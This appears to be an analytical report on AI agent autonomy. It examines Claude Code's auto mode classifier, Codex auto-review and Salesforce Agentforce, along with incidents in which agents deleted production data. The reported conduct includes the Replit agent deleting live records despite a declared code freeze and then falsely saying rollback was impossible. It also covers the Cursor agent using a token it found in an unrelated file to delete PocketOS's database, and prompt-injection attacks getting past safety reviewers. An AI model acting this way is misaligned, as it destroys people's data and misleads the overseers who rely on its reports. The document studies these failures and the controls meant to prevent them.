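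Anthropic compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged under each setting. If its systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the overall rates of harm would be equal. Users also chose whether to use auto mode at that time, and they may have used it for safer work.

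At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier works. But with a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto would have to check how many of the blocks were justified before the figure could support Anthropic's conclusion.

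Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11% of the planted commands through. He wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

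### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an opt-in research preview for customers on the Team plan. On 14 August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic published the first error rates, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) shows that the version extending this default further was out by 28 September. Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, including those that customers run through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In late October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

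Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval, as do unattended runs. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it beforehand.

A default matters because most people probably leave it alone. Vonk (2026) had chosen auto mode months earlier, but observed in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. When Anthropic made the change, users who had never touched the settings moved from manual approval to auto mode. Those who had already set another starting mode kept it, although some received a one-time offer to switch, so someone who had set Claude Code to skip permissions could continue with no checks.

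In March, Anthropic had described auto mode as meant for people who skipped permissions and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the time. The August change mainly affected a different group, people who still approved actions by hand. Anthropic justified it with a new comparison, asking whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". A weakness of this standard is that it gets easier to meet as users grow more tired. A fixed limit on harmful actions per 10,000 would avoid this problem, but Anthropic did not publish one.

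The announcement made a commercial case for auto mode as well as a safety case. According to Anthropic, Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, and auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newer models running for hours. Teams that adopted it early may have been more productive anyway, so the 25% doesn't measure auto mode's effect. The figure also counts proposed changes whether or not they are useful.

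Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the classifier's tokens in August, and said it planned to do the same for other customers. This probably improves safety, because people have a reason to skip a check that costs extra. In late November, separate classifier calls still counted towards the token use of Enterprise customers and those paying for direct access, but Anthropic had begun building the review into the main model's requests, which avoids a separate call.

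### What administrators can enforce

Administrators can change the default starting mode or turn auto mode off for everyone. Turning it off is a much stronger control, because developers can normally switch modes during a session with a keystroke.

They can also keep auto mode and add fixed rules. A "deny" rule blocks an action before the classifier sees it, and nobody can override one that administrators set centrally. An "ask" rule brings back the approval prompt for a particular action, such as sending code to a shared repository. This fits the evidence on approval fatigue, because a developer is more likely to read the prompts when there are three a day than when there are 300.

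Company rules written in ordinary language are less dependable than "deny" rules. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that administrators can describe risky actions for the classifier to block, but a developer can add a personal exception that overrides some of these descriptions. Anthropic states that this combination of administrator and developer settings is not a hard policy boundary. A firm under deadline pressure should therefore put its most important limits in "deny" rules, which a hurried developer cannot relax.

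### How rival agents ask for approval

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and needs approval only to go beyond it. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, can give that approval in place of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use, OpenAI counted 9,280 that stayed inside the sandbox and 720 that needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven, and only three of the denials led Codex to stop and ask a person. OpenAI reports that Codex stops roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

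Auto-review's 99% approval rate is higher than that of Claude Code's human users, which is another reason not to treat 93% or 97% as proof of carelessness. Codex also depends less on its reviewer, because the reviewer's mistakes affect only the 7% of actions that leave the sandbox. In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

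OpenAI's documentation still listed the user as the default reviewer in May 2026, so customers had to opt in to automatic review. Other products are designed to make approvals more informative. Devin, another coding agent, asks for approval of a plan instead of each step, and Google's Gemini CLI can explain why a command is risky.

OpenAI also lets administrators set requirements that users cannot change, which *Managed configuration* distinguishes from defaults that users can change. A requirement can cover who reviews approvals and whether the agent must stay in its sandbox. OpenAI uses these controls for its own staff. According to its *Running Codex safely*, automatic review is on and the permitted sandbox settings do not include full access.

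## Agents that deleted production data

Claude Code's classifier and Codex's sandbox are meant to stop a dangerous command before it does harm. In three widely reported deletions from 2025 and 2026, nothing stopped the command in time. How much was lost depended on how much data the command could reach and whether a working copy existed elsewhere. The broadcaster in the third case denies that an agent acted on its own.

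### Replit and the SaaStr database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it on Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it. According to SaaStr, when some database queries came back empty, the agent responded with destructive commands. It deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

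Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Both were only text in a conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent could change live data because Replit apps used a single database for both development and live use. SaaStr accepts some of the blame because its team had never considered that the two might share a database.

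A separate production database would have stopped the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised one within days, to "prevent this categorically", in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported on 24 July that a test version was available. Replit also promised better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent, and gave the agent access to the company's documentation.

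Keeping separate development and production databases slows development. A single database had made changes simpler, according to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of Replit's engineering post. With two, someone has to apply each change in the data's structure to the live one, or build a tool that does. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a thread on Replit's forum, one developer complained that the test version had no way to convert a field that already held live data. In another thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user called the separation "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Someone suggested pointing the live app at the development database, which would remove the protection.

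Replit now creates a production database automatically when a user publishes an app that has data, but users on its older database service have to turn this on themselves. Replit's documentation includes a sample prompt for having the agent run a read-only query on the production database, so the agent can still look at live data.

Lemkin recovered the data through a rollback, which the agent had told him was impossible. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr lost time, and Masad offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). The app was still under construction, so the deletion probably did little harm to anyone outside the company.

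The agent's false statement about rollback is a reason to distrust its other explanations. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent "admitted" to panicking and quoted it as saying it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was nine days old. A language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may not be the real one. Logs of the agent's commands and permissions are much better evidence of the cause.

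### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and a single command deleted them in nine seconds.

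Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited powers. According to Crane, the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane says he did not know it could also delete data. He maintains that every Railway token has full powers. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS had an account-wide token, the broadest kind, although narrower ones existed. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

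Both descriptions fit the same token, since Crane describes its purpose and Abdelwahab its reach. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer one. Railway's narrower tokens limit access to one workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab does not mention a token for PocketOS's own scripts that could manage web addresses and nothing else. The addresses presumably belonged to the live product, so even a narrower token might have been able to delete the live volume. Crane was therefore wrong that Railway's tokens had no limits, but he may have been right that the limit he needed did not exist. Customers were still asking for more closely restricted keys afterwards, in a forum thread started by sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

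A delay before permanent deletion would have prevented most of the damage, and Railway had already built one. In March 2025, it introduced a 48-hour wait for deleted projects because customers kept removing them by accident (Railway, 2025). Volumes deleted through its website had the same protection, but deletions made through its programming interface, which scripts and agents use, took effect immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that those deletions would also wait 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

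This control is cheap, since storing a volume for two more days costs about a fifteenth as much as storing it for a month. The delay can confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon thought the delete command had failed and kept repeating it. The delay protects data only if the agent cannot skip it, and Railway's original version for projects let users force an immediate deletion.

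PocketOS could also have protected itself by keeping recent backups outside Railway. Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but PocketOS's most recent separate copy was three months old. Setting up daily copies with another provider would cost $720 plus storage, if it took an engineer one day at the $90 an hour used earlier. In the post, Crane blames Cursor and Railway at length but does not discuss the lack of a recent separate copy.

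Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. Programmers discussing his post on Hacker News pointed out that an agent would answer "yes" to an ordinary confirmation, and one called the deletion "a privilege issue, not an execution issue". Others described protections that Amazon and Google already offer, such as a setting that someone must switch off before deleting a database. An agent with enough access could switch off that setting too, so restricting the credential matters more.

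An approval control may also have failed. Commenters quoted a post in which Crane said Cursor was in plan mode, which he says is marketed as keeping an agent read-only until a person approves. One commenter accused him of lying, while another reported seeing agents edit files in similar modes. Cursor's logs could show whether the control failed.

Much of the loss fell on PocketOS's customers, which were small car rental firms. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The firms lost this time even though they had not chosen the agent or the hosting company.

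Railway restored the data on Sunday evening, within an hour, from backups it keeps for disasters, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. The same article says a three-month gap remained, but Abdelwahab says the customer is back with "all their data", and Tom's Hardware also reports that PocketOS got its data back. Railway's version is probably correct, because the gap matches what Crane described on Saturday, before the restoration, although the company has an interest in reporting a full recovery.

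### A Swedish television season

The evidence is much thinner for *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition that lost the final cut of a whole season weeks before its premiere. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said the deletion happened after the production company, Mastiff, let an AI agent into its server. The sources apparently did not describe the agent's task, and the only permission they mentioned was access to the server.

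The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" and moved the premiere from 22 November to the following year. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an agent had "acted independently" and blamed the "human factor". An agent could still have deleted the files because somebody gave it too much access or told it to delete the wrong folder, just as Amazon's explanation of "user error" in the Kiro outage didn't rule out an agent's involvement. Lindqvist's account is also consistent with a person deleting the files without any AI.

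Lindqvist called the failed backup the big problem. A working backup would have saved the season no matter who deleted it, and would have required some storage and occasional checks that the files could be restored. Mastiff now has to edit the season again from the surviving raw footage, with help from hundreds of people, and TV4 lost its autumn premiere. Landymore mentions no change in Mastiff's controls.

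### Cyera's catalogue of 188 cases

Cyera, a data security company, has tried to collect such cases systematically. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, security news and discussion threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

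| Type of damage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silently corrupted data or results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial harm | 19 |
| Total | 218 |

The total matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to two categories, but the article does not explain the discrepancy. It also describes the 188 first as cases of direct harm without an attacker and later as cases that involved production environments. A separate post by Cyera uses the second description, "188 hit production". A case could meet one definition but not the other. For example, an agent that deletes an engineer's only copy of unfinished code causes direct harm without affecting production.

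Several examples don't clearly show an agent damaging an enterprise. In one, Claude Code moved about 1,446 units of a cryptocurrency between two wallets belonging to the same user. In another, a Sears customer-service system exposed 3.7 million records, which the article attributes to badly configured storage or access controls. The example of silent corruption describes a scenario from a report on deceptive AI behaviour and names no affected company. An independent reviewer using a strict definition might therefore count far fewer than 188.

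Cyera has a commercial interest in reporting a large number of incidents. Its article recommends applying data-loss prevention and related policies to agents, and Cyera sells products for both. Two months later, it published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), part of a series promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian. The incidents may still be real, but Cyera has little reason to exclude doubtful ones.

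The AI Incident Database is easier to check than Cyera's article because it groups and links to the reports on each incident, while the article describes only some of its cases. However, anyone can submit a report to the database, and the quality varies. One of the five reports under the Kiro incident, AI Incident Database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), is a personal blog post that retells the news. The title of the database's Replit entry still refers to "Loss of Production Data" and omits the recovery of that data.

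The PocketOS incident also appears in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is labeled "AI generated". Cyera drew on both databases, and all three accounts probably go back largely to Crane's post, so they are not independent confirmation of the incident.

### The missing denominator

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Lemkin's agent was able to delete data and did so despite his warnings, so a firm should not count written instructions as a control. The PocketOS case shows that an agent may find and use a credential that nobody meant it to have.

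A failure rate also requires the number of times agents ran, including all the runs in which nothing went wrong, and the share of failures that became public:

failures per run = public failures ÷ (share of failures made public × number of runs)

Neither of the last two figures is known. The table applies the formula to Cyera's 188 cases, using invented values for both.

| Share of failures made public | If agents ran 100 million times | If agents ran 10 billion times |
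|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 530 | 1 in 53,000 |

The highest rate is 10,000 times the lowest, and the same 188 cases are consistent with both. That range is too wide to help a firm decide whether to let an agent work on a live database.

The missing figures also make trends hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp increase from December, which they connect to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. If public cases rose tenfold while agent use rose twentyfold, each run would be half as likely as before to produce a public failure. More press interest could also raise the count, even if agents failed no more often.

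Firms have good reasons to keep failures private. Halamish and Tokarev note that a company may say nothing if it contains the damage quickly, and may never notice an exposed password or a changed permission. Crane had a reason to publish because he wanted Railway's help, and Lemkin was already describing his experiment in public. Public cases probably over-represent small firms without good backups, since a firm that restores its data in ten minutes has little reason to report the incident. Public cases therefore provide almost no evidence of how often controls work.

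Hosting companies could produce better figures. Railway can now measure the share of volume deletions that customers cancel within 48 hours. Some cancellations would reflect a change of mind, and Railway would need to separate agents' deletions from people's, but this share would be much closer to an error rate than any list of disasters. A framework for granting autonomy could then set a limit on the share.

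### Commercial haste or old mistakes

Crane blames an industry that connects agents to production systems faster than it builds safeguards. *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. If that alone explains these losses, people should have been losing data in the same ways without agents.

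Railway had such a case eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described trying to fix a conflict between two volumes by deleting one through the same programming interface, but deleted the wrong one, which held the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent, although a developer who had used one might have written the same thing. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took therefore had little to do with AI, because the interface deleted data at once whoever made the request.

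Older mistakes explain much of the damage. Replit kept live and test data together, PocketOS left a powerful token in a file and had no recent separate backup, and Mastiff's backup did not work. Any of these mistakes could have caused a disaster without an agent.

Agents still make such mistakes more dangerous, and only partly because they act quickly. As in the Kiro outage, an engineer with the same access would probably have hesitated, and Abdelwahab notes that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift. A token with excessive permissions may go unused for years until an agent finds it while looking for a way around an obstacle. Firms therefore need to correct old permissions before giving agents more autonomy, even if those permissions have never caused trouble.

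The evidence for commercial haste is weaker and mostly concerns the vendors. Replit offered separate databases within about a week of the deletion, which suggests it could have done so earlier. The shared database made the product simpler for beginners, which helps sales but is also a legitimate design aim. Crane says Railway's customers had asked for years for more restricted tokens, and that the company was promoting a new way to connect agents the day before his data disappeared. However, the agent used the older interface instead, which Railway had left unchanged partly because customers' automated scripts relied on it.

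Publicity may have affected the response. Railway changed the interface within days of Crane's widely read post, and its chief executive personally restored his data. The public thread about the earlier deletion shows no recovery and closed automatically. However, the customer had opened a duplicate thread, where more may have happened. Eleven days is too short to show that Railway would have ignored the problem without the publicity.

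None of the accounts describes anyone removing a safeguard to meet a deadline. Haste is a plausible reason why the vendors had not fixed known weaknesses, but the weaknesses alone are enough to explain how the data disappeared. Railway's internal planning records could provide stronger evidence of commercial pressure. Such pressure would have contributed directly to PocketOS's loss if, after March 2025, engineers proposed applying the 48-hour delay to the programming interface as well, and managers postponed that change to work on features for agents.

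## Salesforce Agentforce: selling autonomy to enterprises

Replit and Railway each fixed a weakness within days of a public failure. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer records, revised its agent product, Agentforce, gradually over two years of use by paying customers. The agents mostly answer customers' questions and update records. Salesforce's announcements and price lists show how much autonomy it was selling at each point, but it has published very little about how often the agents make mistakes.

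### A "limitless workforce"

Salesforce released Agentforce on 29 October 2024 and wrote that it "doesn't depend on human engagement to get work done" (Salesforce, 2024). A change in a database or a signal from another program could start an agent without anyone asking. In one of the company's examples, a bank's agent identifies unauthorised charges with the customer, notifies the merchants and issues provisional credits with the bank's money before any employee steps in. That agent would count as acting alone on the ladder of autonomy.

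Salesforce made conflicting promises about control in the same announcement. It offered a record of agents' actions, handovers to staff and "design decisions to ensure proper human oversight", but also a digital workforce that "operates without constraints". It had little evidence that agents could work unsupervised. Customers had built more than 10,000 agents at its Dreamforce conference, but that doesn't show they trusted them to deal with customers. The publisher Wiley reported that case resolution rose by more than 40% compared with its old bot. If the old bot had resolved 20% of cases, a 40% increase would bring that to only 28%.

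Seven weeks later, Salesforce (2024) presented Agentforce 2.0 as a "digital labor platform", and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, promised "a limitless workforce". A firm that thinks it is buying labour will compare the price with wages instead of the price of other software, and it saves money only if it needs fewer staff. Several of the customers Salesforce quoted, including Finnair and SharkNinja, described their plans for the product.

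The strongest figures came from Salesforce's own help site, where Agentforce was "solving 83% of customer queries without a human", had halved the number of issues that needed staff, and had nearly doubled its weekly conversations. These figures are consistent if, for example, weekly conversations rose from 100 to 200 while the cases that reached staff fell from 68 to 34. The agent would then be handling 83% of conversations but would only have halved the staff's caseload, because many of the conversations were new. Salesforce did not define "solving", so the 83% might include customers who accepted a wrong answer or gave up.

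### Cutting support jobs

Salesforce cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 in 2025, after projecting that Agentforce could handle nearly half of customer interactions, according to Open Magazine's *Salesforce's AI Reality Check*. SightsIn Plus reports that Benioff linked the cuts to Agentforce's success, but it gives two figures for the jobs cut, 4,000 and nearly 4,500.

The cut closely matches the projection, since 4,000 is 44% of 9,000. If agents took half of the cases, each remaining employee would have about 10% fewer than before. If agents took only 40%, each would have 8% more, and those cases would probably be harder. Open Magazine reports that executives later acknowledged that AI could manage the volume but still struggled with complex, high-stakes cases.

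Cuts of this size make it harder to tighten controls later. Sending more cases to people requires staff to handle them, and once a firm has counted the savings, rehiring looks like a new expense. No published evidence shows that Salesforce kept its agents' limits loose for this reason. By 2026 the company was using more modest language, telling investors that cases on its help site "are resolved by agents and humans" (Salesforce, 2026).

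### How prices reward fewer handovers

Salesforce has charged for Agentforce in at least five ways. The launch price was $2 per conversation. Salesforce Ben recounts that this price drew some criticism, after which Salesforce (2025) introduced Flex Credits, which cost $0.10 for each action an agent takes. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* also lists monthly fees per user and a charge of $2 for each case that its Help Agent resolves. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes a fixed fee for unlimited use over two or three years.

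| Basis of the price | Salesforce's income if the agent finishes the case | Income if a person takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | $2 | $2 |
| Action | $0.10 for each action | $0.10 for each action before the handover |
| User (from $125 a month for unmetered use) | No change | No change |
| Resolution | $2 | Nothing |
| Fixed fee | No change | No change |

When Salesforce charges per conversation, it earns the same whether or not a person takes over, so it gains mainly when a firm sends more conversations to the agent. When it charges per action, it earns more from an agent that keeps working than from one that stops early to ask for help. Salesforce justified per-action pricing by comparing a lawyer who charges $300 an hour with a teenager who mows lawns for $30. But a standard action costs $0.10 whether the agent looks up an email address or changes a customer's record, so the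 price does not reflect how much harm a mistake could do.

Pricing per resolution gives Salesforce the most direct incentive to keep cases away from staff. Mansfield, of the consultancy UpperEdge, explains that Salesforce charges nothing if the customer gives negative feedback, asks for a person, or has the case escalated to the service desk. This appeals to buyers, who no longer pay for visible failures, and gives Salesforce a reason to make its agents more accurate. But Salesforce also loses income whenever a buyer adds a rule that sends cases to staff.

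Suppose a retailer has 10,000 cases a month and the agent finishes 6,000 of them, earning Salesforce $2 each, or $12,000. The retailer then decides that a clerk must handle every refund above $100, which moves 500 cases to staff. Salesforce loses $1,000 a month. If each case costs $6 in a clerk's time, the retailer pays $3,000 more in wages and $1,000 less to Salesforce, so its costs rise by $2,000. The retailer therefore has twice as much to gain as Salesforce from dropping the rule. The pressure to avoid using staff comes from the cost of wages, and charging for each case the agent finishes removes a supplier's reason to argue against it.

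Neither company necessarily loses money when a customer fails to notice an error. If the agent wrongly denies refunds to 300 people and they accept the answer, the retailer keeps their money and Salesforce could collect $600 for resolving their cases. The customers bear the loss, and their cases would count as successes under the billing rules. Mansfield advises buyers to put a clear definition of a resolution in the contract, along with reports to verify the bill. UpperEdge sells help with such negotiations, but the advice is sound. A retailer could also have staff check a random sample of the resolved cases.

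Under a fixed fee, by contrast, the buyer pays nothing extra for another thousand agent tasks but must still pay the staff who check them, so supervision becomes the cost that grows with use. Forrester reports that Miguel Milano, Salesforce's chief revenue officer, accepts losses on some AI deals, which suggests that Salesforce values wide use of its agents more than immediate income from them.

### Fixed rules for steps that must not vary

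In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce executives had become less sure of the models behind Agentforce. Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*, contrasted this with a year in which Benioff promoted the product as a way to save money. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing, said the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago".

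Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Agents were also prone to "drift", losing track of their task when a user asked a distracting question. An account of the same report on the investors' site Longport adds that a model given more than eight instructions began to omit some.

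Small error rates add up when an agent has many instructions. If a model follows each of eight instructions 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it follows all eight in about 92% of conversations (0.99⁸). In 10,000 conversations, it would miss at least one instruction in about 770. That may be tolerable if the missed instruction is to greet the customer by name, but not if it is to check the customer's identity.

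Salesforce responded with more "deterministic" automation, in which ordinary software follows predefined steps and gives the same result for the same input. In the refund example, a language model could still work out from a rambling message that a customer wants a refund for a broken kettle. A fixed program would then check the customer's identity, the purchase date and the amount, in that order, and pay only if all three passed. The model could still write the reply, but it could not skip any of the checks.

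Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that Salesforce called The Information's account of the change an oversimplification. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) presents the change as a response to customers, who had moved from asking what AI could do next to asking whether it was reliable enough for important work. According to the company, they wanted agents that could follow policies, comply with regulations and "execute correctly every time".

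*What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* also rejects the idea that Salesforce had retreated, and criticises commentators who treated the use of fixed rules as an admission that AI had failed. This view has some support, because Agentforce could already run workflows that customers had built with fixed steps when it launched in 2024. But a model that chooses when to run a workflow can choose wrongly, and Salesforce had advertised this freedom to choose as an advantage over older chatbots. Parulekar's remark is also hard to explain if Salesforce had changed only its emphasis.

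Fixed rules limit what the model decides, but they do not necessarily restore human review. A refund that passes the three checks still goes out without anyone approving it. A firm might even let the agent handle more cases once the rules are in place, and would be right to if the rules prevented the costly errors. The change therefore tightened one kind of control without clearly reducing autonomy. A rule that is badly written or based on a bad policy will also produce the same mistake every time it applies.

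### Agentforce in late 2026

Salesforce continued to sell agents but changed how it named and measured them. It added "Agentforce" to the names of about two dozen products in October 2025 and removed it from some of the largest within a year, according to *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026). Its main sales product, Sales Cloud, became Agentforce Sales and then Sales Cloud again. Salesforce had also created a revenue category called "Agentforce Apps", on the grounds that agents were now part of every application. Income in that category is therefore a poor guide to how much work agents do.

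| Period | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| To February 2026 | 29,000 deals since launch; Agentforce revenue of $800 million a year | State of AI's *Salesforce AI Ecosystem* (2026) |
| First quarter of fiscal 2027 | About $1.2 billion a year | Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* |
| Second quarter | More than $1.5 billion a year | The same |
| Third quarter, to 31 October 2026 | 7.2 billion tasks; no separate Agentforce revenue | The same |

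The February figures average about $27,600 a year per deal. At the launch price of $2 per conversation, that would buy about 38 conversations a day. A few large contracts probably raise the average, so the typical deployment may have been smaller. In August, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* covered a customer report that found customers were still working out how to benefit from agents. Even $1.5 billion is only about 3% of Salesforce's expected full-year revenue, which is $46.25 billion to $46.4 billion according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

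The number of tasks is a poor measure of autonomy. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) attributes the 7.2 billion to "AI agents and features", which could include summarising a document for an employee. At $0.10 each, that many tasks a quarter would bring in $2.9 billion a year, nearly twice the last revenue figure, so many of them were probably discounted, covered by other fees or not chargeable. Salesforce also recalculated the previous quarter's total as 4 billion. Neither total measures how many cases went to a person or how many the agents got wrong.

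Salesforce now also sells its controls to firms that use other companies' agents. In August, Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic, called Claudeforce, that lets sales staff take "governed action" on Salesforce data from inside Claude. A similar connection to ChatGPT followed in December. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, said companies' existing permissions, workflows and controls "carry through". Firms therefore don't have to rewrite their rules. But they set many of those permissions with employees in mind, and Amazon's Kiro outage showed the risk of letting an agent work with an engineer's access.

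Salesforce also bought one maker of customer service products, Fin, for $3.6 billion and agreed to buy another, Cresta, for $2.7 billion. The combined price is about four times Agentforce's last reported annual revenue, which suggests that Salesforce expects demand for automated support to keep growing, whatever its executives think of the models.

### Whether customers tightened the controls

Salesforce's turn towards fixed rules is fairly good evidence that buyers can tighten controls without a regulator ordering it. Customers wanted dependable agents, and the company gave rules a larger role. Under its newest pricing, it charges nothing for cases the agent visibly fails to resolve. Some buyers were paying for control from the start. Hasan, a customer, told VentureBeat that anyone could build a chatbot with the same underlying models, and that Agentforce had helped his company separate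 its customer and order data from the model.

Salesforce also had commercial reasons for the change. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models behind Agentforce to everyone, so Salesforce needs to offer something they do not, and reliable workflows are an obvious choice. Commercial pressure can therefore favour control when a vendor can sell it as a product. Regulation may also have influenced the change indirectly, since Salesforce mentions customers who wanted agents to respect regulations. A bank that asks its supplier for fixed identity checks is probably thinking of its regulator as well as its customers.

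This kind of feedback works best for errors the buyer can see and has to pay for. A retailer will complain if an agent skips a step and pays the same refund twice. It is less likely to discover that an agent has been refusing valid refunds, and it has less reason to object. Salesforce has not published error rates from before and after the change, so the size of any improvement is unknown. It could help by reporting how many resolved cases customers reopen within 30 days, with separate figures for steps run by a model and steps run by fixed rules.

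### Survey questions with a safeguard built in

Other vendors use surveys to suggest that buyers are ready for more autonomy. Caylent, for example, found that 98% of leaders would let agents change production systems with the right safeguards. But each respondent can imagine whatever safeguards would satisfy them, so a leader would answer no only if they believed that no safeguard could ever be enough.

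The table shows how 100 managers with very different views could produce the same result. The numbers are invented.

| What the manager would need before allowing autonomous changes | Managers |
|---|---|
| The controls the firm has today | 15 |
| Tested rollback and tighter permissions | 35 |
| A person who approves every change | 30 |
| A guarantee against errors that no vendor offers | 18 |
| Nothing would be enough | 2 |

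If asked whether they would allow such changes "with safeguards", 98 of these managers could say yes. But only 15 would allow them tomorrow, and another 30 want a person to approve every change, so the agent would not be acting autonomously. A better question would name the safeguards and ask whether the firm already has them.

Removing the condition can produce a very different answer. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025 and found that only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. The contrast with Caylent's 98% is more striking because Gartner's 15% includes leaders who were only considering such agents. But the two surveys reached different people at different times, so wording does not explain the whole gap.

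CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, reported that all 500 executives it surveyed plan to expand their use of agents. The result doesn't measure autonomy, because a firm that goes from one agent to two is expanding its use even if a person approves everything both agents do. The unanimous response is also a reason to question how CrewAI found its respondents. If just 1% of executives had no plans to expand, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them 99.3% of the time. The sample probably left out firms with little interest in agents, or the question made "no" an unlikely answer.

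### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

Gartner (2025) forecast in June that firms would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. It also warned of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots, assistants and older automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors were genuine.

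Relabelling chatbots as AI agents makes it harder to judge how much autonomy firms have granted. A company that buys a renamed chatbot may say in a survey that it uses AI agents, although the software only answers questions. Agentforce is more than a renamed chatbot, because its agents take actions. But Salesforce also made agents harder to count by putting the Agentforce name on two dozen products, including a sales system that existed long before Agentforce.

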